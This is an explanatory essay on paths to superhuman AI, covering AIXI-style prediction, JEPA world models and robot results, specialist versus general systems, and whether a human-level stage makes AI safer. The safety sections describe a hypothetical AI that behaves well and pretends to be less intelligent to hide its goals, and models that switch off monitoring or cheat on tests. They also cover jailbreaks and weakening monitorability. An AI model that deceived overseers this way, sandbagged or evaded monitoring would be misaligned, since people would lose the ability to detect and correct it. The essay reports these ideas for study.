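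He still held the first claim with high confidence for systems well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and with less confidence at lower levels. He thought the process might start below human level in a system whose parts were easier to test separately than a person's.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some support to that last idea. Its first agent solved only a fifth of the SWE-bench tasks, yet it made changes that more than doubled its score. Self-improvement can therefore begin before a system matches people in general, which is evidence against needing human level as a target. But the agent depended on a model trained on human data, so the result doesn't show that developers can start without such data.

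### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

Genewein and colleagues, who again include Hutter and Legg, argue that pretraining a language model can be read as a limited approximation of the predictor inside AIXI. If they are right, developers who start from human text may already be approximating part of an ideal agent.

The argument begins with the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next letter a probability of 1/2, an efficient code can store that letter in one bit. A letter with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probabilities to the text that comes next, so it also minimizes the length of the encoded text. AIXI's predictor, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, does the same in an ideal form. It can compress any computable sequence almost as well as the shortest program that generates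 it.

A network can also learn to weigh hypotheses without being programmed to. Suppose developers train a network to predict flips from a great many coins, with every possible bias equally common. To predict well, the network has to infer a new coin's bias from the flips it has seen. After three heads in four flips, the best prediction is the one Bayes' rule gives, a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. A network that predicts this way has learned to behave as if it were updating its belief in each possible bias, even though its weights no longer change after training.

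Genewein and colleagues extend this from coins to data from the internet. Text contains traces of many processes and tasks, from arithmetic to court cases, and a large enough model should learn to recognise which one it faces and predict accordingly. They say such training could, in principle, produce Solomonoff's predictor. They also cite work showing that the predictor could handle most of what makes AIXI difficult. Developers would then have to add planning, perhaps through reinforcement learning or by letting the model search through possible answers.

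This weakens the contrast between starting from human data and designing for superhuman ability. A developer could favour pretraining because it copies what people know or because it is the most practical known way to approximate an ideal predictor, and might build much the same system either way.

Genewein and colleagues call the argument incomplete and inconclusive. It assumes that the network is large and flexible enough to represent the right predictor, and that training can find it. The theory guarantees neither, and it doesn't establish how much computing a given improvement would take. Straightforward algorithms that approximate AIXI need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. Pretraining has done far better in practice, but its success so far can't show how close it will get to the ideal.

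Current models also lack parts of AIXI besides the predictor. AIXI never stops learning, whereas Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the weaknesses of today's models, along with very long tasks and robust planning. They consider how far reinforcement learning, or the software around a model, supplies AIXI's decision-making an open question.

Predictions of what other people do can also be a poor guide to the effects of the model's own actions. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, medical records may show that people who take it die more often. A model trained on the records could predict those deaths correctly but wrongly conclude that it should withhold the drug. AIXI avoids much of this problem because its hypotheses are about the effects of its own actions, which it can test.

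The training data also matter, because Solomonoff's predictor allows for every computable source, while the internet contains only what people happened to record. Suppose the developers of the coin network had trained it only on coins that were fair or favoured heads. The best predictor for that data would give heads a chance of at least 50 per cent even after a hundred tails in a row, because it would have no hypothesis in which tails were more likely. A real network might generalise better, but its training wouldn't optimise for that. The theory therefore has its own version of the human-data ceiling, which more text of the same kind wouldn't remove. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from a wide range of interesting sources. These could include simulations and an agent's own experience, which is where Silver and Sutton want to begin.

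## World models and superhuman specialists

An ideal predictor would be good at everything, but Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, think developers should aim for specialised systems. Each would far exceed people at particular tasks because it could learn new ones fast. The researchers argue that people are not general, and that specialists will outperform general systems anyway.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

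Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as the goal. A system with SAI can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. It doesn't have to start out good at any of them. The researchers would measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills, because a list of tasks to test would never end. They accept that human performance can be a useful reference early in development. But they think focusing too much on it could lead developers to aim for the wrong target, since systems that learn by self-play or in simulations can surpass people without imitating them.

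Speed alone is an incomplete measure of SAI. Suppose one agent overtakes the best radiologist after a day of practice and never improves again, while another takes a month but ends up making a tenth as many mistakes. It isn't clear which has more SAI. Prior knowledge also complicates the comparison, because a model that had read every radiology textbook might adapt faster than a better learner that had read none. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence is the closest to SAI, handles this by judging skill relative to prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful.

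A system needs to start with general knowledge to adapt quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, so the data needs no labels. Language models already learn this way, but Goldfeder and colleagues would rather have a system predict an abstract description of the world than words or pixels, and use those predictions as a world model. An agent that can simulate an action before taking it may manage a new task with little or no practice.

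They also argue that predicting one word at a time is unreliable over long stretches, because errors build up. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500. This assumes that the model can't recover from an error, but a coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message often can. World models also accumulate errors when they predict far ahead, so the argument gives little reason to prefer them.

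### How JEPA works

LeCun introduced his preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. An embedding is the set of numbers with which a network represents an input. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that LeCun and others at Meta used to control robot arms. It works as follows:

1. The researchers hide parts of videos and train two networks together. An encoder turns the visible parts into an embedding, and a predictor uses it to predict the embedding of the hidden parts. This stage used more than a million hours of internet video.
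2. They freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. From the embedding of the current picture, the arm's position and an action, it predicts the embedding of the next picture.
3. To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into an embedding.
4. The program tries hundreds of possible actions in the predictor and measures how far each predicted result is from the goal. It then samples new actions similar to the best ones, and repeats this several times.
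5. The robot performs the first action of the best plan, takes a new picture and returns to step 4.

Step 4 looks for the actions that minimise this quantity:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here â is a sequence of T possible actions, s is the arm's current position, and z_k is the embedding of the current picture. P is the predictor's estimate of the embedding after those actions, and z_g is the embedding of the goal. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If an embedding had only two numbers and the goal were (3, 1), an action with the predicted result (2.5, 1.2) would score 0.7 and beat one with the predicted result (1, 1), which would score 2.

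In the first step, the encoder could make the predictor always right by giving every video the same embedding, but the system would then be useless. To prevent this, the researchers take the target embeddings from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training can't directly adjust to make the targets easier.

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because it has a fixed list of them, but nobody could list every possible next picture. A model that predicts pixels therefore has to fill in details that nobody could foresee, such as the position of every leaf on a tree in the wind. JEPA's encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the trunk, so the predictor doesn't have to guess where each leaf will be. This advantage doesn't depend on the embedding being smaller than the picture. In the robot experiments, each colour picture had 196,608 numbers and its embedding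 had 360,448.

But the encoder might leave out something important. If it discarded a hairline crack in a glass as noise, planning could not take the crack into account. The predictor also gives only one future for each plan, even when several are likely. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, mentions a version of JEPA that can represent several futures, but says researchers have tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

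### Results with robots

Assran and colleagues tested their system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy the actions of people operating robots, and with Cosmos, a model that generates video. They tested Cosmos in only one laboratory. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2, second lab |
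| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

Each figure for a single laboratory comes from only ten attempts, so small differences mean little. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, which is probably noise. But its lead over Octo is much too large to be noise. Octo also started from more than a million robot recordings, compared with about 23,000 for V-JEPA 2.

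People operated the robots in V-JEPA 2's training videos, but the predictor learned what each action did rather than which action a person would choose. It could therefore learn as much from a failed attempt as from a successful one, and could plan movements that nobody had demonstrated. This avoids one kind of human-data ceiling, but the system still needed to stay fairly close to the movements in its data, so the researchers limited each action to about 13 centimetres.

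Predicting embeddings was also much faster. Cosmos took four minutes to test 800 possibilities and choose an action, while V-JEPA 2 tested 8,000 in 16 seconds on the same kind of chip, making it 150 times faster per possibility.

The system was still far below human level. It was allowed 18 actions to move a cup, which at 16 seconds each would take nearly five minutes. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well. For pick-and-place tasks, they gave the system two pictures of intermediate stages as well as the final goal.

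A newer system needs only one goal picture. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The data included 6,692 hours of video with recorded actions, more than 100 times the amount used for V-JEPA 2. As the researchers used more computing, prediction error fell along a regular curve and planning succeeded more often. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 arithmetic operations could solve tasks that required handling objects and planning more than one step ahead. On real robots, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

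These results are encouraging for JEPA because developers can forecast how much a larger model will improve. They also show that JEPA improves with broader training, which fits poorly with a case for specialisation.

*La-JEPA* (2026) avoids the slow search over actions by using a model that learns to predict future embeddings during training but then generates actions directly. *CoT-WAM* (2026) trains a world model together with a model that understands language and works out the next part of a task. On two real robot tasks, sorting produce and wiping a table, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent for an earlier system without the language-understanding model. So world models may be useful alongside language models even if they don't replace them.

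### AMI Labs and its rivals

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. AMI Labs says on its website that it wants to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. It uses essentially the same method as JEPA, in which a system learns abstract representations of sensor data, ignores unpredictable details and plans by predicting the effects of actions. It hopes to sell applications in industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare.

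In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun says that AMI Labs starts with fundamental research and can't release a product in three months. The company plans to publish code and has an early partnership with Nabla, a French digital health company. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that LeCun also wants to develop a "universal world model" as the basis for a general intelligent system, but has given no date for a first model.

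AMI Labs' home page listed no results in June 2026. In September, ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, cited the company as a leading example of secrecy in the field. The best public evidence for AMI's approach is still the work at Meta. Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, helped develop V-JEPA 2.

AMI Labs says that generative models, which produce the data itself, work poorly for much real-world sensor data. Several rivals disagree. In November 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns the result into video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that the video lets people check the predictions against what happens. This is a fair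 point, because although a JEPA system can compare its predicted embedding with the next one it observes, that comparison can't reveal errors about anything the encoder ignores.

The American company Odyssey also generates video. Inc. Russia reports that Odyssey wants to use one world model for robots, drones and game characters, with a small specialised controller for each. Odyssey says a controller trained on about two hours of the video game GTA V could play another game, Red Dead Redemption 2, without further training.

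### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case for specialisation on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that truly general intelligence isn't feasible, and that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem.

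Suppose, for example, that a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit sequence of zeros and ones and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences. For each three-digit beginning, one sequence ends in 0 and another in 1, so every rule for guessing, however sensible, is right in exactly 8 of the 16 cases.

Now suppose the world produces only four of these sequences: 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010. The rule "repeat the last digit" gets the two steady sequences right and the two alternating ones wrong, so it is a specialist. The rule "repeat the digit before last" gets all four right, so it is more general than the specialist and just as good at the specialist's task.

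Real problems have structure too. Objects keep their shape, causes come before effects, and the same arithmetic works in banking and in chemistry. The theorem doesn't prevent one system from using all of this. It also applies to specialists, since a protein-folding program would do no better than chance when averaged over every possible set of physical laws. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because that measure doesn't count all environments equally.

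Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources is stronger. Developers with a fixed amount of computing power will usually get the best protein-folding system by using all of it on proteins. Training on several tasks at once can also cause negative transfer, where learning one task makes a system worse at another.

When developers need many tasks done, one system that learns them all can require less training than separate specialists. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 60 units of training in skills that all ten share and 40 units in skills specific to that task. Ten separate specialists would need 1,000 units, while one system that learned the shared skills once would need 60 + 10 × 40, or 460. Negative transfer would have to increase the task-specific training to about 2.4 times as much before the specialists required less training overall. Developers could also avoid most of the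 interference by training one system on the shared skills, making ten copies and specialising each copy. Odyssey's controllers and the many products that companies build on one language model work roughly this way.

### Where specialists lead

The record differs between fields.

| Field | Leading approach | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protein structure | Specialist | AlphaFold made dramatic gains with an architecture and training designed for the task |
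| Chess | Specialist | The strongest programs play nothing else, or train separately for each game |
| Predicting a cook's next action from video | General encoder with a small added network | V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7, against 27.6 for the best earlier model |
| Reconstructing scenes in 3D | General model, by its maker's account | World Labs says Atlas beats specialised models |
| Programming | General language models with added software | Coding agents such as Claude Code |

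The cooking result is particularly awkward for Goldfeder and colleagues because it comes from LeCun's own research. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with three models that other researchers had trained specifically to anticipate actions. V-JEPA 2's encoder had learned from general video, and they added only a small network trained for the task. The score is the percentage of cases in which the correct action is among the model's top five guesses, averaged over the actions. In its *Atlas* (2026) announcement, World Labs makes a similar claim about 3D reconstruction, though about its own product.

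Specialists seem to do best at tasks like chess, which have an exact measure of success and draw on little outside knowledge. Writing accounting software, by contrast, may require an understanding of tax law, which a model trained only on code would lack. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for specialisation inside a larger system, such as a model that sends each input to different groups of its own parameters. If that counts as specialisation, many general models are already collections of specialists, and the argument is partly about terminology.

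### Superhuman services without a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) had already described how AI could exceed people at nearly everything without anyone building a general agent. Drexler thinks of AI as a set of services, such as translating a document or designing a part. As AI automates more of the research behind these services, developers can produce new ones faster. Eventually the services include developing further services, and together they cover almost any task. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

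If someone needs a system to design bridges, the development services produce one. That system doesn't need to do anything else, and no system has to rewrite its own code. The development process as a whole can acquire new skills, rather than any one product. Drexler thinks people overlook this possibility because they model AI on themselves. A person both learns and performs, but a translation system can perform superbly after training without learning anything in use.

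Drexler would limit what his specialist AI systems do rather than what they know. A good translation service, for example, may need knowledge of nearly everything, because a translator who reads "he picked up the bat" has to know whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. His approach fits current technology better than strictly dividing knowledge between specialists would, because language models get much of their skill from broad training.

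Evidence from Anthropic suggests Drexler was right that AI could speed up AI research without an agent that improves itself. He also argued that general agents would offer "no compelling value" over services, but so far customers seem to disagree. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general models that can write code, summarise contracts and plan a trip, and most users find it easier to ask one model than to commission a new system for each job. Drexler's account of AI services could still describe much of how these models are used, since a company may give a general model one limited task and stop it when the task is done. But the technology doesn't force companies to use it that way, and Drexler recognises that comprehensive services could make dangerous general agents easier to build.

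Microsoft's goal of "humanist superintelligence" is similar. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced it in November 2025, wants AI that far exceeds people on important problems, such as medical diagnosis, while staying within limits and under human control. Fletcher and Khan infer from Microsoft's description of AGI that the company sees human-level AI as a step towards something else. Suleyman favours specialised AI mainly for the sake of control, while Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to perform better. If a general system turned out to be the best at diagnosing diseases, their argument for a specialist would fail, but Suleyman's might still hold.

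### Whether specialists add up to a general system

A large enough set of specialists might pass Google DeepMind's test for superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. But someone or something has to divide each problem into parts, choose a specialist for each part and notice when no specialist fits.

If people make these decisions, they limit the speed of the whole system, as they do in partly automated research. Keeping control might be worth the slower pace, but a competitor who automated the decisions could work much faster.

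If an AI system makes the decisions, it needs to know something about every field involved. For example, it has to recognise when predicting a protein's structure would help and judge whether the result makes sense, even if a specialist system makes the prediction. A system that could do this in nearly every field, with specialists to call on, would be a superhuman general intelligence in practice, even if each of its parts were narrow.

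SAI's final abilities would closely resemble those of Sutskever's learner, which could learn every job. People can coordinate specialists and do AI research, so a system that meets the definition of SAI must be able to learn to do both better than they can. Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal is therefore more a different way to organise and measure superhuman general ability than an alternative to it.

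Their approach could still bypass human level. AlphaFold and the chess programs surpassed people without any human-level AI to help build them. But each took skilled engineers years, and there are far too many human tasks to repeat that effort for each one. The plan needs a system that can turn itself into a new specialist with much less effort. V-JEPA 2 made a start, using under 62 hours of robot video and no practice in the laboratories where it was tested. However, it grasped a box in only a quarter of its attempts.

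## Whether a human-level stage makes superhuman AI safer

A developer who could build superhuman AI directly might still do better to build human-level AI first, because the direct route could be more dangerous. A system far more capable than people could do enormous harm if it pursued the wrong goals, and people might be unable to stop it. Supporters of a human-level stage give three main reasons to think it would help: developers can correct failures that appear when people use weaker systems, human-level systems could do much of the research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), and systems that learned from human data are easier to understand.

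### Correcting failures in use

In his interview with Sutskever, Patel said he couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and it is much harder to find a bug in Linux. He attributed this mostly to people using the products, noticing failures and correcting them. He saw no reason superhuman AI should be different.

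Wide use can reveal failures that are too rare for a company's own tests to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations. A company that tests it in 1,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the problem. If a million people have one conversation each, the problem will appear about 100 times.

But using a human-level system can reveal only the faults that system has. Watching a model that can't switch off its own monitoring doesn't show what a more capable one would do with that ability. Engineers can also learn from a plane crash because it leaves most of the world unharmed, whereas a superhuman system's first serious failure might be impossible to undo.

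A capable system might also hide its faults. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) illustrates Yudkowsky's worry with an AI that wants to destroy humanity. The AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it suspects it would need an IQ of 800 to build the weapon it wants. Its best strategy is to behave well for a year, and perhaps to pretend to be less intelligent, so its users would find nothing to correct during that time.

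Patel's argument is strongest when each system is only slightly more capable than the last, because most of the new system's faults will then be familiar and it will have few new ways to do damage. This is a reason to take small steps at any level of capability, not just up to human level. A developer would keep the benefit by continuing in small steps beyond human level, but would lose most of it by stopping there and then making one huge leap.

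### AI that does alignment research

Human level does have special importance in the second argument, because a system about as good as a human researcher might be capable enough to help with alignment but still weak enough for people to control.

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Sutskever, who were both at OpenAI then, proposed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on a huge amount of computing power. OpenAI promised the project 20 per cent of the computing it had secured by then, and hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years. The plan had three parts:

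1. Train the automated researcher, using other AI systems to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone.
2. Check it by automatically searching for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the network.
3. Deliberately train some misaligned models, to confirm that the checks would catch them.

One problem is that people would eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem by training GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered. For example, if the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model gets 90 per cent after training on correct answers but 81 per cent after training on the weak model's answers,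 the strong model has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70 per cent.

With the best method, GPT-4 performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, better than GPT-2, the model that supervised it. It did much worse at predicting which of two answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. The experiment also didn't test deception, since GPT-4 had no incentive to exploit GPT-2's mistakes.

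OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after Leike and Sutskever left. Leike complained publicly that the company had prioritized products over safety. A company may plan to use a human-level stage for safety and then change its priorities before reaching that stage.

People also have to tell good alignment research from bad. AlphaEvolve can improve a program because a computer scores each attempt, but there is no such score for whether an idea would keep a superintelligence under control. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that an AI that doesn't care about solving alignment will at best care about impressing people, and that wrong alignment ideas have often impressed people.

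More AI researchers wouldn't fix this by themselves. Suppose they produce 1,000 proposals, of which 10 would work, and human reviewers accept 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The reviewers will accept 9 good proposals and 99 bad ones, so only about 8 per cent of what they accept will work. With ten times as many proposals, the share would still be 8 per cent. If the reviewers accepted only 1 per cent of the bad proposals, the share would rise to 48 per cent. AI could also help reviewers reject bad proposals by finding errors in them, as long as people could check the errors it pointed out.

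The same AI could also work on making AI more capable, where progress is easier to measure. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this finding concerned well-specified tasks. If AI speeds up both kinds of research but helps less with alignment, safety could fall further behind. A developer could compensate by assigning most of its AI researchers to alignment, but its other work would then progress more slowly.

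The plan doesn't require a company to release anything. A straight-shot developer could build human-level AI alignment researchers, use them in private and release only the final system.

### Research by people and AI together

Weston and Foerster, who worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that developers should build AI to do research with people instead of without them. They call this co-improvement. People and AI would work together at every stage, from choosing problems to designing and running experiments and working out what went wrong. Companies got better coding models by measuring and training coding skill, and Weston and Foerster want them to do the same for research collaboration.

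Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be both faster and safer than AI that improves itself alone. It would be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and because AI can't yet do all the research. They point out that past breakthroughs took people a lot of work and many dead ends, and often needed new data and a new method at the same time, as with the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet neural network. Co-improvement would be safer because people could steer the work at every step. They still expect the result to be a superintelligence that can improve itself.

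Their position paper reports no experiments. Its claim about speed fits the evidence so far, since AI has sped up AI research mostly by assisting people. But if people always keep a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast as it would without AI, and a rival that handed over the last tenth would not have this limit. Co-improvement may therefore be the fastest and safest method only until AI can do the whole job well. After that, developers would have to give up speed to keep people involved.

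Weston and Foerster also argue that some harms happen because models aren't capable enough. Their example is jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules and the model doesn't understand what is happening. A more capable model might recognize the trick, which is a good reason to think that capability can improve safety in some ways. But more capability doesn't help with a model that understands its rules and breaks them anyway.

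### Whether human data makes a system easier to understand

A model trained on human text can write out its reasoning in a human language before it answers. If it plans to cheat on a test, the plan may appear in that reasoning, where a person or another program can read it. The model's concepts also come largely from people. AlphaZero, by contrast, learned its own way of judging positions and outputs only moves and numbers.

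Self-taught agents that act in the world could be harder to supervise for the same reason. In a passage that Weston and Foerster quote, Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene" in what an agent does.

This argument is about what a system learns from. A superhuman system trained on human text might be easier to understand than a human-level one that had learned only from its own experience.

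The advantage may also shrink as developers add more reinforcement learning. Rewarding only correct answers does not train a model to keep its reasoning readable, or to write down the considerations that actually led to the answer. Weston and Foerster list drift away from human reasoning as an open problem for models that learn from their own output. OpenAI says in its statement on control that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It wants the conditions for passing its first proposed capability threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model.

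Human data also contains many examples of lying and manipulation. A model that has learned from them may fail in ways that people recognise, which makes the failures easier to detect, but it may also be better at lying and manipulating.

### How long the stage would last

All of these benefits take time. Suppose it takes three months to notice a serious fault, find its cause, correct it and confirm that the correction works. Developers can go through this process eight times if human-level AI lasts for two years before something far more capable replaces it, but they can't finish even once if it lasts only a month.

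Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects the change to be fairly gradual. He and Yudkowsky discussed his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* in writing in 2021. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of about 3 per cent a year. A four-year doubling would mean about 19 per cent, so people would notice that something extraordinary was happening before the fastest growth began.

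He reasons that anyone who can build an impressive thing could have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and people would have used it. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Even so, according to Astral Codex Ten, he put the probability of a fast change at about one in three.

Yudkowsky replies that some inventions are useless until they work. His example is the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly rather than giving an earlier failed one four times the wingspan. He also compares AI to human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and nuclear weapons.

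Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could improve it a lot. AI companies do select for usefulness, so if a simple change would make their product ten times better, they have probably made it already.

The debate was partly about how visible AI progress would be. Yudkowsky argued that regulation can keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, out of the economy for years, so AI might improve steadily in the laboratory while economic output barely changed. People could then be taken by surprise even if Christiano were right about the technology.

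Language models have so far developed more like Christiano predicted, since companies sold weak versions for years before they had strong ones. But world output is growing far more slowly than 19 per cent a year, and the disputed part of the prediction is about what happens after AI can do most research.

The answer affects what people should do now. If Christiano is right, they can test AI slightly below human level, see how it behaves and persuade governments to prepare. If Yudkowsky is right, researchers need a working theory of alignment before the critical system exists, and they will have to develop it without experimenting on anything similar. Astral Codex Ten points out that the fast case has one advantage, since a single developer would control the whole process and a careful one could do everything right without first winning over governments and competitors.

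### A brain in a box

Byrnes expects an even shorter warning than most researchers do, because he thinks superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI. His argument runs:

1. The human brain proves that there is a much better learning algorithm than today's. The design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also describe the rest of the body, so it can't be extremely complicated.
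2. Language models lack this algorithm and will never reach superintelligence. Someone will eventually find it, probably in 5 to 25 years.
3. It will need very little computing. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system.
4. It won't get human skills cheaply by imitating text, so it will look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it can do important things that language models can't, its developers will need at most about 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence.
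5. So the whole change, from seemingly irrelevant to far superhuman, will take at most about two years. A single training run might be enough, and developers will probably not release anything before it is over.

Byrnes supports the fourth step with the example of AlphaZero. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player and very little more to get it far beyond that. The argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, although that could shorten the period further.

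He doesn't recommend this route, and he thinks the people looking for the new algorithm are part of the problem. He wants researchers to work on its safety now, while the algorithm still looks unimportant.

If Byrnes is right, releasing language models in stages would do little to prepare anyone. Developers would learn to correct the faults of one kind of AI and then face another with different faults. Governments couldn't easily slow the development of this second kind, because tens of thousands of people would have enough computing power to build it. He thinks that even a careful group with a large lead could prolong the transition by only a few months.

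The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes's post, expects weaker versions of the new method to come first and expects developers to combine them with language models. He argues that a simple central idea wouldn't make the method quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's systems took years of research. He also doubts the new method would have to do without imitation, since developers can combine imitation with almost any kind of learning.

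Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much more computing a system needs to pass through the human range. He placed a skilled Go player two standard deviations above the median player, better than about 98 per cent of players, and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above it. The program seemed to gain between two and four standard deviations for every tenfold increase in computing. He expects a slower rate, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, when AI is matching the best people. The table shows how much more computing would be needed if each rate held over the whole distance, and how long that increase would take if effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

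| Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Extra computing needed | Time at tenfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 standard deviations | About 24 times | 1.4 years |
| 2 standard deviations | About 560 times | 2.8 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | About 38,000 times | 4.6 years |

These times assume that the new method starts on the largest computers available, as Greenblatt expects. Byrnes imagines researchers using something like ten specialised chips. If they succeeded and then moved to a data centre with 100,000 such chips, they would immediately have 10,000 times as much computing power, which is more than the first two rows require. The length of any human-level stage therefore depends heavily on how much computing power the method needs when it first works.

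History gives both of them some support. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. He also said that the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any experiment. Important ideas can therefore begin on small computers. But neither system was close to general human-level ability, and Patel noted that the transformer became standard only as researchers confirmed that it worked at larger and larger scales.

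Another commenter argued that evolution improves animals through many small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself. So if the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, an AI with half of them should already be useful, and finding the rest might take years. A third commenter compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the engine gradually, but a copy built piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place. In a similar reply, Byrnes accepts that partial versions will do something, but thinks they won't do anything that language models can't until the work is nearly finished.

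Byrnes's second step is the easiest to test. He expected language models to remain research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that they already contribute much more than such tools do. That makes it more likely that they will reach human level at research before anyone finds his algorithm, or that they will help find it. The evidence doesn't show that the algorithm would take long to become superhuman once someone had it. In a later note, Byrnes said he had looked into progress in language model algorithms and stood by his argument.

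### Competition and the straight shot

Even a long human-level stage would help only if developers used the time well, and competition makes that harder. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly warned that competition makes it harder to put safety first.

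Competition can also limit what developers learn from staged release. A company that releases a stronger model because a rival has just done so may not yet have found the faults in its previous one, even if the new model is only slightly stronger.

Sutskever's main reason for a straight shot to superhuman AI is that it avoids market competition. He told Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race", which forces difficult trade-offs, while a company with no products can concentrate on research and enter the market only when it is ready.

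He also gave two reasons why his company, SSI, might change its plan. Superintelligence could take a long time to build, which would make waiting impractical, and he sees value in people being able to see the most powerful AI out in the world. He thinks reading an essay about what AI will do can't compare with watching AI do it.

The second reason had become more important to him over the previous year. He compared imagining future AI to imagining old age when you're young, because you can discuss it without really feeling it. He thinks most people who work on AI have this difficulty. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors would start working together on it, and governments and the public would want to act.

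OpenAI now wants AI developers to agree on safety standards, and has published its progress in perplexity even though this information is commercially sensitive. This supports Sutskever's view that people change their behaviour when they can see powerful AI, although OpenAI's experience with its own models may have mattered more than the public's.

Sutskever also said that he would release a superintelligence gradually even under a straight shot, so SSI's choice is less stark than its slogan suggests. But a gradual release that starts with a superhuman learner would still give the public no practice with weaker ones.

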